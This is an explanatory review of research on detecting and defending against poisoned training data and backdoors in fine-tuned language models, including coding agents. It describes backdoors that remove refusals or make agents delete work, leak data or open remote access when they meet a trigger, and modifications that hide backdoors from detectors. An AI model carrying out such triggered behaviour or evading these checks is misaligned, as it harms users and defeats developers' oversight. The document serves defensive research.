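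An exact repeat of the 2025 test will soon be impossible. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions. Twelve of the thirteen test models were based on these two. Anyone who wants to measure progress will have to rebuild the fine-tuning jobs on other models, and could include far more than the original five benign jobs.

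## Can poisoning be detected from the trained model alone?

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model usually gets the weights without the training data. Even a developer who has the data may see nothing wrong, as with the covert preference data of Draganov and colleagues. Several detectors from 2026 therefore examine the trained model without the training data, and they have found many planted behaviours. Most of them need the original model for comparison, and most of the tests used small models fine-tuned on data that was at least 1% poisoned.

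These detectors assess only the trained model, so they can't identify which training examples to remove. This hardly matters to someone who can reject a downloaded model and choose another, but a developer who trained the model still has to find the poisoned examples before training again.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a detector based on the idea that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's activations before it visibly changes the answers. Activations also change for harmless reasons, such as a new writing style, so CANARY filters the difference through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of formatting. The procedure has six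 steps:

1. Train the sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of the original model.
2. Run 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the relevant field through the original and the fine-tuned model, and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Express the difference as features, set the style features to zero, and convert the rest back into activations.
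5. Square the length of the result and average it over the prompts.
6. Raise an alarm if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tuned models.

For a single prompt *x*, the score is

*S*(*x*) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(*h*(tuned) − *h*(original))))‖²

where the *h*s are the activations, Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and the mask removes the style features. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one style feature by 3 and one content feature by 1, and the two are at right angles. The squared length of the whole difference is 10, mostly because of style. With the mask, the score is 1, and a model that had changed only its style would score 0.

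Nobody has to label harmful examples, and neither model has to generate text. However, the last step requires clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which a developer may have to train.

Parekh tested CANARY mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and benign medical advice. The table also shows whether exaggerating the differences between the two models' outputs produced any clear harm.

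| Poisoned share of the data | AUC | Gap between clean and poisoned scores, in standard deviations | Harm visible in exaggerated outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 3.28 | No |
| 2% | 1.000 | 3.41 | No |
| 5% | 1.000 | 3.47 | No |
| 7.5% | 1.000 | 3.31 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.000 | 2.99 | Yes |
| 15% | 1.000 | 3.59 | Yes |
| 20% | 1.000 | 3.67 | Yes |

At the alarm threshold, CANARY detected every model with 1% poisoned data. Parekh puts the false positive rate below 2.5%, based on where the threshold lies rather than on a count of false alarms.

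In the third column, the gap is nearly the same at 1% and 20% poison. Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest detectable share of poison, which assumes that the score rises in proportion to that share. The gap at 20% should then be about twenty times the gap at 1%. The score may therefore be responding to some other difference between the clean and poisoned training runs. Adding random tokens or harmless text in the style of a legal persona gave an AUC of about 0.5, so the score does not respond to every change in the data.

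The AUC was lower on SmolLM2, whose clean scores varied much more, at about 0.82. It was also lower, at 0.82 to 0.86, when Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with a small version of LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included CANARY in a comparison on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the test. They used LoRA and had to adapt CANARY to their setting, so this is not an exact replication, but these results are a better guide than an AUC of 1.000 to what a developer could expect on a model of useful size.

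### Telling compliance from refusal

A detector for safety data has to distinguish a model that has learned to answer harmful requests from one that has learned to refuse them. Bao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order. One model in each pair received harmful answers to the harmful prompts, and the other received refusals. Their detector, TRACE, distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.988.

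TRACE uses only the change in the weights. The developer first fine-tunes several reference models from the same original, some on harmful answers, some on refusals and some on ordinary tasks. TRACE then finds the mixture of these reference changes that comes closest to the change in the suspect model:

change ≈ *γ*(harmful) × *μ*(harmful) + *γ*(other) × *μ*(other)

score = *γ*(harmful) / (*γ*(harmful) + *γ*(other))

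Here *μ*(harmful) is the average change in the reference models trained on harmful answers, and *μ*(other) is halfway between the averages for refusals and ordinary tasks. If the best fit has *γ*s of 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score rises steadily with the harmful share of the data, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that 25% of the data was harmful. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough to nearly match the full method's performance. In the other three tests, including two with unfamiliar training data, the AUC was between 0.911 and 1.000.

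The score depends much more on the share of harmful examples than on their number. This could be a serious weakness in large datasets. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely grows with the size of the dataset, so an attack could keep working in larger datasets while the signal fades. Most of the models used to establish the link between the score and the share of harmful examples were trained on only 100 examples.

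The harmful answers in these tests also had no trigger. Bulut notes that TRACE could detect backdoors with triggers only when the reference models included backdoored ones, and that its AUC was then 0.72.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran a similar control with a real backdoor. They trained five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one of which complied with harmful requests when its trigger was present. They compared each version with the original model and converted the differences in weights, activations or outputs into ranked lists of words. The best method found the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output, then estimated which words those directions make more or less likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word related to the planted behaviour was among the first ten.

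For the backdoor that removed refusals, the related words were those of a refusal, such as "cannot" and "unethical". A control model had learned to refuse every harmful request, with or without the trigger. With LoRA, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. With full fine-tuning, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model. The lists therefore show that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not whether it weakened or strengthened them. TRACE probably did better on a similar question because it has reference models trained to refuse.

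Petrowitsch and colleagues also modified their backdoors to avoid detection. One modification hid the backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activations. Another, which they tried on only one backdoor, hid it from comparisons of weights. No detection method withstood both modifications. They poisoned between 20% and 50% of the training data, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the methods can detect rare poison.

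### Poison that acts on one task

Some poison has no trigger phrase and takes effect whenever the model does a certain task, such as writing poetry. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this kind of poison in two stages, using only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models.

The first stage gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their probabilities for the next token differ. It sends the three tasks with the largest average difference to the second stage. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage samples 90 responses per task from each model. It raises an alarm if a string of up to six words appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

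Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which were intended to make the model include a name, a sentence or members of a category in its responses. They counted an attack as successful if the intended content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task.

| Poisoned models | Number | Detected when given the task | Detected with the right task by the full method |
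|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 53 | 49 | 45 |
| Weaker attack | 55 | 15 | 11 |
| All | 108 | 64 | 56 |

Detection is more likely when an attack succeeds, partly by design, because the alarm threshold is the same 60% that defines a successful attack. Most of the missed models rarely produced the planted content. Missing them may be acceptable when that content is a misplaced country name, but a model that gives dangerous instructions half the time would also count as a weaker attack.

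When given the task, the second stage detected 15 of 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 25 of 36 with 50. It raised no false alarms in 430 clean task evaluations, but these came from only 30 models, so they are not independent. The full method wrongly flagged one of the 30 clean models and, depending on the random sampling, one or two of 48 others.

Much of this accuracy comes from comparing each model with the original model. Without that comparison, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 96 of the 430 clean evaluations, because many phrases are common in a given task. The accuracy also depends on the developer's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

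None of the planted content concerned safety. The second stage would probably do badly on content that did, because like the TF-IDF method it looks for repeated wording, which is more common in refusals than in harmful answers.

### Why jailbreak strings are false leads

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor the original model. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover the triggers. When the trigger was present, some models answered harmful requests, some labelled harmful prompts as safe, and others wrote negatively, either in general or about one person.

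The simplest search worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts, making about 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had deliberately included the trigger among the candidates. A defender could test a model's entire vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but could not test every possible phrase.

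Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They search for any text that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely, which includes ordinary jailbreak strings. Some of the models were so easy to jailbreak that random tokens worked. On one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical random token led to harmful answers 53% of the time. The real trigger ranked first on a Qwen3-4B model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful prompts safe. On another Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

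A string that produces harmful answers therefore shows that the model can misbehave, but not that anyone planted a trigger. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to the input. They start from *B*, the strength of the activations along a direction associated with refusing, and compute how the gradient of *B* with respect to the weights changes as the input changes. If *σ* is the largest such effect, each candidate string gets the ratio

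*ρ* = *σ*(with the string) / *σ*(without it)

Planted triggers seem to make the model's computation bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio *ρ*. It is usually higher for jailbreak strings. Keeping only strings with *ρ* of 0.80 or less removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also uses a cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear which value would suit a new model.

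Hughes and colleagues suggest being suspicious of any model that is unusually easy to jailbreak. This weakness is a reason not to release a model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. Many of their backdoored models also differed from matching clean models by up to 10% on a test of truthfulness, but a defender who has only the trained model can't make that comparison.

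### Reading a summary of the weight changes

In November 2026, Bulut tested whether a language model can find a backdoor without running the suspect model on any text. A script subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and prints the vocabulary tokens that the change affects most, in two tables on one page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It gives a probability that the fine-tuned model does something else relevant to security, and Bulut counts anything above 50% as a flag.

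The backdoor made a small code-writing model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong address when a trigger was present, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean comparison models showed this.

| Poisoned share of the data | Models flagged |
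|---|---|
| 22% | 15 of 16 |
| 11% | 14 of 15 |
| 4% | 11 of 16 |
| None | 7 of 320 |

Overall, the reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 poisoned models (85%), and its false positive rate was 2.2%. The drop at 4% amounts to only a few models, so chance may explain part of it. Scarce evidence is also a plausible cause, because five of the seven missed models came from that group and their pages had only one or two rows that revealed the backdoor. When Bulut deleted the revealing rows from every page, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models. When he instead deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

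If 10 of 1,000 models were backdoored, the reviewer would flag eight or nine of them and about 22 clean ones, for a precision of 28%.

The page suited this backdoor because Bulut had designed it with such address changes in mind. With it, the reviewer flagged only 6 of 15 models that made an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA. A second page took less compute to produce and listed the tokens that became more likely when both models read the example tasks. With that page, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones. Producing a page without running the model therefore did not improve detection.

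The description of the intended change is useful for safety data, where training is often meant to change refusals. When the description allowed the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models. However, Bulut did not test changes in refusal behaviour, so it is unclear whether a page like this could show if refusals had become stronger or weaker.

### What each method needs

Two other methods do not need the exact original model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take any public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts do not include the trigger or anything close to it, the imitating model won't learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger.

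*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that uses only the model's text inputs and outputs. Each answer is fed back to the model as its next prompt, for up to ten steps, so that the conversation drifts toward the fine-tuning data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, but only 23 of 120 runs (19.2%) succeeded, so a developer needs several starting prompts. Precision was 92.0%, but the planted outputs were explicit malicious strings, which are easy to recognise.

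| Method | Access to the suspect | Models for comparison | What the developer must supply | Safety behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh, CANARY | Activations | Original and clean fine-tuned models | Prompts from the right field | Harmful medical advice |
| Bao and colleagues, TRACE | Weights | Original, plus harmful and harmless reference models | Examples of the harmful behaviour | Harmful answers and refusals |
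| Sun and colleagues | Outputs with token probabilities | Original | A list that includes the poisoned task | None |
| Hughes and colleagues | Outputs, and weights for the filter | None | The unwanted behaviour and candidate triggers | Harmful answers, mislabelled prompts |
| Bulut, weight summary | Weights | Original and clean fine-tuned models | The intended change and example tasks | None (insecure web requests) |
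| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations | Any clean public model | Ordinary prompts and a broad test set | Jailbreak backdoors, among others |
| Hasan and Hossain | Text | None | A way to recognise malicious output | None (malicious strings) |

A company that runs its own fine-tuning service has the original model and can train clean models for comparison, so it can use nearly all of these methods. Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin may be limited to those that don't require the original model.

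None of the tests used poison that causes needless refusals. TRACE could mistake such poison for good safety training, because its harmless reference models include some trained only to refuse. Only Haselhorst and colleagues studied preference data. They examined two Llama 2 models in which others had planted jailbreak triggers through poisoned preference comparisons. Their method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how differently the suspect and the imitation processed them. Its top ten scored 0.68 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

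### From an alarm back to the data

If a detector describes what changed, a developer who has the data knows what to search for. Bulut's reviewer correctly identified the new ending of the web addresses in all 40 models it flagged, and a text search for that ending would find the poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues' method identifies a task and suspicious strings. Among the 72 models with a planted fixed name or sentence, the full method listed the exact text for 25, and part of the text would often be enough for a search.

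A recovered trigger is useful in the same way. Even if the trigger is a common word that many clean examples contain, the developer can use it to brief an informed reviewer.

Other methods give less specific clues. CANARY also scores individual prompts, and in one test the highest-scoring quarter led to harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those in the middle. A developer could start by checking training examples on subjects similar to those of the high-scoring prompts. With the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, they could score the training prompts directly, provided they had not trained the imitation on the suspect data, because it might then have learned the backdoor too.

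Sparse autoencoders might also help. In models with a harmless backdoor that switched the language, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. A developer could look for training examples that activate such a feature. But the researchers already had prompts with the trigger, and some of the features that detected it did not control the behaviour.

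A model may repeat some of its poisoned data. Sun and colleagues ran an existing trigger scanner, which prompts a model to output memorised text, on 18 of their poisoned models. The scanner flagged none of them because there was no trigger to reconstruct, but the text from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content. A developer could match such fragments against the dataset, although most of the recovered strings were generic or only described the task.

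None of these studies then searched a training set, so it is unknown how many poisoned examples such a search would find. For covert poison, it may find very few. The reviewer in Draganov and colleagues' study missed almost all of it, despite having a description of the poison at least as good as any that an alarm from the model could have provided.

After an alarm, retraining on parts of the data could help locate the poison. If it came from one supplier, leaving out each supplier in turn might reveal which one. Repeatedly halving the data at random would work less well, because each half would contain about half of the poisoned examples. After a few splits, no part would have enough to install the backdoor, and the alarm would stop while all the poison was still in the dataset.

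## What can developers do while screening remains unreliable?

Developers can make poisoning harder without recognising poisoned examples. They can control who supplies the data, stop files from changing after review, and limit what the finished model can do. Each measure leaves gaps, most often for insiders and for trusted suppliers that attackers have compromised. How much effort these measures deserve depends partly on how often people poison real training data, and there is little public evidence on that.

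### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Members of the Poison Fountain campaign, which began in early January 2026, are trying to poison AI training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect computer code full of bugs. An anonymous participant told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore gives no example of a damaged model and leaves open whether companies can easily filter the data out. The article appeared about a week after the launch, too early for a new model trained on the data to show any effect.

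Other groups try to make AI products repeat false statements. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum on data poisoning with 46,000 followers, and reports that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up web page about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating its claims within 24 hours. Companies do not retrain and release their models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the page through live search. The same may be true of the rabies summary. If so, neither case changed the underlying models, and a detector of poisoned training data would not have caught either one.

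Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and gives four main cases:

| Case | What happened | Effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Users rapidly changed its behaviour by talking to it | Yes, through live conversation |
| Warfarin, a blood-thinning drug (2018) | A research study poisoned the data behind a dosing model | None shown |
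| Wikipedia and LAION, an image collection (2023) | Researchers demonstrated that small changes to web sources could enter training data | None shown |
| Pravda network (2014–2025) | A Russian-linked network placed content in open sources, including Wikipedia | Possible through training or live search |

None of the cases described here shows planted training data changing a current language model in public use. Only Tay clearly changed while the public was using it, and it was a much older kind of system.

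The lack of reported successful attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, and a working backdoor gives them little reason to ask to see it, so a successful attack could go unreported.

### Records of where each example came from

A provenance record lists the source of each training example, the date the developer received it, and every later change. For a preference comparison, it would also identify the annotator and the model that wrote each answer. The record lets a developer refuse data of unknown origin and, after an alarm, remove everything from a suspicious contributor without having to recognise which examples are poisoned.

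The record of where training data came from has to be detailed enough to separate contributors. If it lists only a web page's address, it would credit a stranger's comment on that page to the site's owner. A developer could keep articles and discard comments, but this wouldn't help with sites such as Wikipedia, where strangers edit the main text.

Poisoned data can have a complete and accurate provenance record. If a malicious contributor submits 50 examples under a real name, the developer knows whom to blame after discovering the attack, but the record doesn't help the developer discover it. Provenance records are most useful for recovering from an attack and for deterring people who have something to lose.

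### Signed and frozen datasets

Developers can check that a dataset has not changed since someone reviewed it. They compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if any character of the file changes. The publisher can sign this hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is intact and that the keyholder approved it. Developers can freeze a dataset by training only on a version whose hash is on record. When the supplier issues an update, reviewers need to examine only the differences.

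Hash checks stop an attacker who buys an expired web address and replaces its content, as long as the dataset's publisher recorded hashes of the original pages. They don't help if the poison was already there when the publisher signed the file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with plug-ins for AI agents. One malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs plug-ins automatically, and hash checks don't detect its harmful effects. Developers can likewise use a hash to confirm that a preference label is unchanged, but not that it was ever correct.

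Trusted publishers can also lose control of their releases. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two versions of a Microsoft package on PyPI, the public index where programmers normally get Python software, contained code that stole login credentials. Developers who had frozen an earlier version would have avoided both, but automatic updates could have installed them from a source that seemed safe. An attacker who took over a dataset publisher's account could release poisoned data in the same way.

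Freezing safety data is harder than freezing a collection of old books. Developers need fresh jailbreak samples because users keep inventing new jailbreaks, and Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this collection process. One compromise is to quarantine each new batch. The developer trains one test model on the frozen data alone and another on the frozen data plus the new batch, then compares the two. Training on the batch alone would take less compute, but experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that some poison takes effect only after mixing with clean data.

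### Limits on any one contributor

Developers can limit how much data each contributor supplies, which reduces the damage that one malicious person can do. The limit should be a number of examples, not a percentage of the dataset. A 0.1% limit would let one person supply 10 examples to a dataset of 10,000 but 1,000 to a dataset of a million. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs hardly any more poisoned examples for a larger dataset, so a percentage limit protects large datasets less.

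A fixed limit on the number of examples each account can contribute is weak without identity checks. If the limit is 10, an attacker who wanted to plant 250 examples would need 25 accounts. Opening that many is easy on a site that asks only for an email address, and much harder if the developer verifies identities or pays contributors through bank accounts.

Preference data allows a further safeguard, which is to have several people label each comparison and take the majority view. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the annotators, who all vote the same way. If each comparison has one annotator, the attacker decides 5% of the labels. If it has three, chosen at random, the attacker has a majority on only 0.7%. But the attacker also decides the result whenever one malicious annotator joins two honest ones who disagree. The total depends heavily on how often that happens:

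| Honest annotators disagree on | Attacker has a majority | Attacker breaks a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of comparisons | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 30% of comparisons | 0.7% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

These figures are only illustrative, and an honest third vote would have favoured the attacker's label in about half of the ties. Even so, majority voting protects data with clear answers much better than safety data, where honest annotators often disagree. It also triples the cost of labelling.

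Assigning annotation work at random may help more. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, swapping about 500 labels did serious damage because the researchers had picked the comparisons that mattered most for safety. Under random assignment, an attacker who controlled 5% of the annotation work would see about 25 of those 500.

### Trusted sources for safety data

Developers may be unable to vet everyone who contributes to a large instruction dataset, but safety data is often small enough for stricter rules. They could have their own staff write the refusals and label the risky comparisons, and accept outside contributions only for other subjects. Outsiders would then have no hand in the examples that most directly teach a model how to handle harm.

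Ensuring that every refusal in the dataset is genuine doesn't fully protect the model's safety behaviour, because other data can change that behaviour too. For example, insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Developers also can't count on trusted data to dilute the poison, since clean examples of the same kind can strengthen its effect.

Trusted staff can also use an untrustworthy model. Many developers generate training examples with a language model, and Draganov and colleagues showed that generated answers can carry a covert preference that reviewers rarely detect. A trusted supplier could pass on such data unknowingly, so it should record which model wrote each example, where that model came from, and what instructions it received.

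An insider can bypass most controls aimed at outsiders. If Poison Fountain's members do work for AI companies, some of them may have legitimate access to training data. A developer can require a second person to approve every change to the data, and can record the changes in a log that neither person can edit. This makes it harder for one insider to act alone, but two insiders could cooperate. A reviewer could also approve a harmful change in good faith, because poisoned text can look harmless to a person as well as to an automated detector.

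### Microsoft's work on poisoned coding agents

Poisoned training data can do more harm in coding agents because they act on what a model writes. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on a paper from the same month that measured such attacks.

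*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers assumed that an attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download. An agent using the model was meant to delete the user's work, leak data or give the attacker remote access when it came across the trigger in a file or file name. The researchers tested this in isolated environments on five public code projects that were not in the training data.

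| Poisoned examples added to about 2,400 clean ones | Attack success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| Up to about 240 | 0% |
| About 600 | 33%–63% |
| About 1,200 | 84%–95% |

The first row covers only one of the three kinds of attack, but it is encouraging for developers who limit contributions, because a stranger who could add only a few dozen examples would probably have failed here. *SilentCall* found a similar threshold for another backdoor in tool-using models. Limiting contributions does not protect someone who downloads the finished model, because the attacker has already controlled all of its fine-tuning data.

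Further training on harmless tasks did not remove the backdoor. Syros and colleagues gave the poisoned models a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% on the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% on the larger one. The researchers conclude that reinforcing good behaviour is not an effective defence, but their evidence is limited because the extra training lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore the models' coding ability. Longer training aimed at removing the backdoor might work better, although Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that Anthropic found backdoors that survived a range of safety training methods.

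### Tests before release and limits afterwards

Ordinary capability tests can make a poisoned model look attractive. After the extra training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original model. On a second coding benchmark, the poisoned model scored 40.9% and the original scored 42.9%. A developer who chose between the two on these scores alone might well have picked the poisoned one.

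Safety tests have to match the conditions in which people will use the model. Syros and colleagues built one backdoor that worked only if the harness offered a particular tool. When it did, the backdoor succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. It never worked without the tool or in a different harness. A developer who tested the model in a simplified environment would have missed the backdoor, even with the correct trigger.

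Developers should also log every command an agent gives during tests, because some backdoors activate without their trigger. In the target harness, the larger model carried out the attack in 5.0% of runs without a trigger, so 100 ordinary runs would probably have exposed it several times. The smaller model never attacked without the trigger. Developers can also check the agent's written reasoning, where the poisoned models in this study explicitly mentioned the trigger, but the paper cites other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning appeared entirely harmless.

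An auditing agent can search for suspicious behaviour more actively, especially if it can read the training data, but in the 2025 test such an agent missed many attacks. Syros and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the model can do as well as screening it. A developer can run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. The developer can also apply the principle of least privilege, giving the model only the tools and permissions its task requires. A model with no network access cannot send stolen files to an attacker over the internet, even if nobody has noticed the backdoor.

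A sandboxed agent can still cause harm. It might write insecure code that a programmer later copies into a real product. Restricting tools also does little to stop a chatbot from answering harmful questions after a trigger, because the answer itself is the harm. The operator could run a moderation classifier on the outputs, but it would catch openly harmful answers more reliably than disguised ones.

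### Why one defence is not enough

A defence designed for one stage of training may not work against poison from another. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* divides attacks and defences into three stages:

- before fine-tuning, when an attacker may tamper with the base model, and a developer may try to make it more resistant to later attacks
- during fine-tuning, when an attacker may poison the data, and a developer may restrict how training changes the model
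- after fine-tuning, when an attacker may distribute a malicious adapter (a small set of added weights), and a developer may scan or repair the finished model

Li and colleagues ran five sets of experiments that paired attacks from one stage with defences from another. The defences rarely worked, and their effectiveness also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already received safety training. Many of these failures are to be expected. Screening the fine-tuning data, for example, cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, and making the base model more resistant may not help if someone later adds a malicious adapter.

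The attacks' effectiveness also varied from model to model. Methods that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones. Backdoors that spread from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier research, but failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A developer who tests a defence on a small model could therefore credit it with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. To rule this out, the developer needs to check that the attack works on an undefended copy of the same model.

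### Official guidance and company policies

Government advice relies more on controlling data than on detecting poisoned data. For instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) includes hash checks for web content.

In research supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and defence ministry, Hershkovitz makes broader recommendations to governments. Agencies should require provenance and integrity checks when developers create a dataset or model, rather than waiting until deployment. They should also run exercises to see how analysts and officials behave when an AI system gives plausible but unreliable answers. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning.

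In the published rules for their fine-tuning services, Microsoft and OpenAI say that they check uploaded data for harmful content and test the finished models. These checks can stop some malicious customers, but they are not a procedure for finding hidden poison in the companies' own training data. According to Syros and colleagues, people who download open models know little about the training data and have no established way to certify that a model has no backdoor.

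Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for it. For a model developer, that means keeping earlier versions of the model and its datasets, and a record of who supplied what. If investigators later trace a problem to one supplier, the developer can return to a version that predates that supplier's data and retrain without it. Without these versions and records, the developer might have to discard far more data or start again.
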